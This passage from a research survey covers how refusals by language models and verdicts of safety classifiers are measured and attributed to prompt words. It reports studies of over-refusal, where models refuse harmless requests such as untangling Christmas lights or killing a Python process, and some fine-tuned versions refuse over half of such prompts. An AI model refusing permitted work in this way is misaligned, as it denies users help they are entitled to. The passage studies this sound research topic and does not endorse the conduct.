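where z is a token's logit, R contains openings typical of refusals, such as "I" and "Unfortunately", and C contains openings typical of compliance, such as "Sure" and "Here". G is the logarithm of the total probability of R divided by that of C, so shifts within a group cancel out. The grouping suits the model Qwen2.5-Omni, whose 300 recorded refusals all began with "I'm", while none of its 180 compliant answers began with "I". Even so, the paper warns that a change in G doesn't guarantee a change in behaviour.

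The lists of refusal words vary between studies. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) counts "policy" and "illegal" as signs of refusal, and reports that its conclusions hold when the list changes. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) repeats its measurement with 16 sets of control words to test whether the effect is specific to refusal. Both checks would also be useful when attributing a refusal to words in the prompt, because an attribution that depends on the choice of list is not a reliable explanation.

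A list that fits one model may also fail on another. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that some earlier models often refused in set phrases, while other models' refusals varied more. The wording can also depend on the reason for refusing. According to *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), when Qwen3-1.7B declines a question because it lacks the knowledge, it nearly always begins "As of my knowledge cutoff", which a margin between "Sorry" and "Okay" would miss.

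### Looking beyond the first token

Longer openings don't fully solve the problem. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) measured the probability that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model would begin with "I can't", which begins about 88% of its refusals. This probability predicted refusal with an AUROC of only 0.764, where guessing would give 0.5. Even a perfectly accurate attribution of this probability could therefore explain refusals poorly. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) likewise treats a single-token measure as only a proxy.

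Another option is to compare whole responses. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) uses

m = log p(refusal | prompt) − log p(helpful answer | prompt)

This compares two texts instead of two words, which puts the longer text at a disadvantage. For example, a 20-token refusal with an average log-probability of −1 totals −20, while a 300-token helpful answer averaging −0.5 totals −150. The margin favours refusal by 130, although the chatbot might well answer the question. The margin's zero point is therefore not meaningful, but changes in the margin can be, and the paper uses them to compare training methods.

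For reasoning models, the decision whether to refuse may come well after the opening. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) traces how the outcome develops by cutting a model's reasoning after each sentence and having the model complete it ten times. The paper deliberately selects prompts for which different reasoning led to different outcomes, so it doesn't show how common such prompts are. For these prompts, an explanation of the first token can't account for the final decision.

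### What attributions of refusals have found

Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, applied gradient times input to the first six tokens of each answer. Each request has a background sentence, which can sound dangerous or harmless, and a question, which determines whether an answer would do harm. They compared Qwen2.5-7B with three fine-tuned versions. The question received clearly more positive credit than the background only in the version trained to reason about consequences. They infer that this version bases its decisions on consequences, while the others rely more on how a request sounds.

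The models' behaviour only partly supports this. The original model refused 26.0% of the harmless requests that sounded dangerous, the version trained on consequences refused 53.2%, and the other two versions refused 55.0% and 68.8%. A model that had learned to ignore alarming backgrounds should have refused fewer of them than the original. The first six tokens may not be comparable either, because two of the versions learned to write out their reasoning first and the original did not. The researchers acknowledge that their analyses are limited to surface-level correlations.

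In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) studied refusals of harmless requests. They marked the words in each prompt that might trigger a refusal, such as "strangle" in a question about Christmas lights, and used them to test how well SHAP, integrated gradients and removing words identify the triggers. The marked words are only those the researchers expected to trigger refusals, so a method can agree with them and still be wrong about the model. Of the three methods, only removal directly measures what happens without a particular word.

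*Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (2025) ranked words across many false refusals. Models from the same family tended to react to similar words, and words about theft or insults ranked high in several families. The Qwen and Gemma models also reacted to the fragment "ians". That fragment could come from names for groups of people, but confirming this would require a further test, such as replacing the group name in otherwise identical requests.

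### When the verdict is "safe"

There is much less evidence about "safe" verdicts, and they are harder to explain. An unsafe verdict can usually be traced to something in the text, while a safe one may result from the absence of anything harmful. Suppose a classifier starts from a score of −6, blocks messages that score above 0, and gives "What time is it in Oslo?" a score of −6. Deleting any word leaves the score about the same. The starting value explains the score, so highlighting a word would be misleading.

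Some safe verdicts depend on particular words. If "How do I kill a Python process?" scores −1 and deleting "Python process" raises the score to 1.5, those two words keep the message below the threshold. An explanation should show negative contributions as well as positive ones. LEG can't do this because it has only two labels for words, so the words that GPT-4o-mini cites as reasons for a safe verdict get the same label as "the" and "of".

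TRACE requires a quotation for every verdict, even when the text is safe, as 43% of its prompts and 55% of its final answers are. A guard can quote a refusal to show that an answer is safe, but in an ordinary answer such as a recipe, almost any sentence would serve, and two sensible readers could choose passages with no words in common. Wu and colleagues average the overlap over safe and unsafe texts, so such disagreements may account for some of the low scores.

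A model can also highlight evidence of harm in a conversation that it classifies as safe. Subramanian and colleagues tested MTAG-Probe on 587 harmless conversations that touch on dangerous subjects. It highlighted evidence of harm in 248 of them but classified only 120 as unsafe, so at least 128 conversations had highlighted evidence and a safe verdict. This can happen because the model has separate heads for verdicts and evidence.

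Pairs of requests are a better test. For several types of prompt, Yuan and colleagues wrote an unsafe counterpart by changing the element that makes the request safe, such as replacing "a tangled mess of Christmas lights" with "a person" as the thing to be strangled. If a classifier allows the first request and blocks the second, the object of the verb accounts for the safe verdict. If it allows both, its verdict on the first is correct, but there is no evidence that the verdict depended on the lights.
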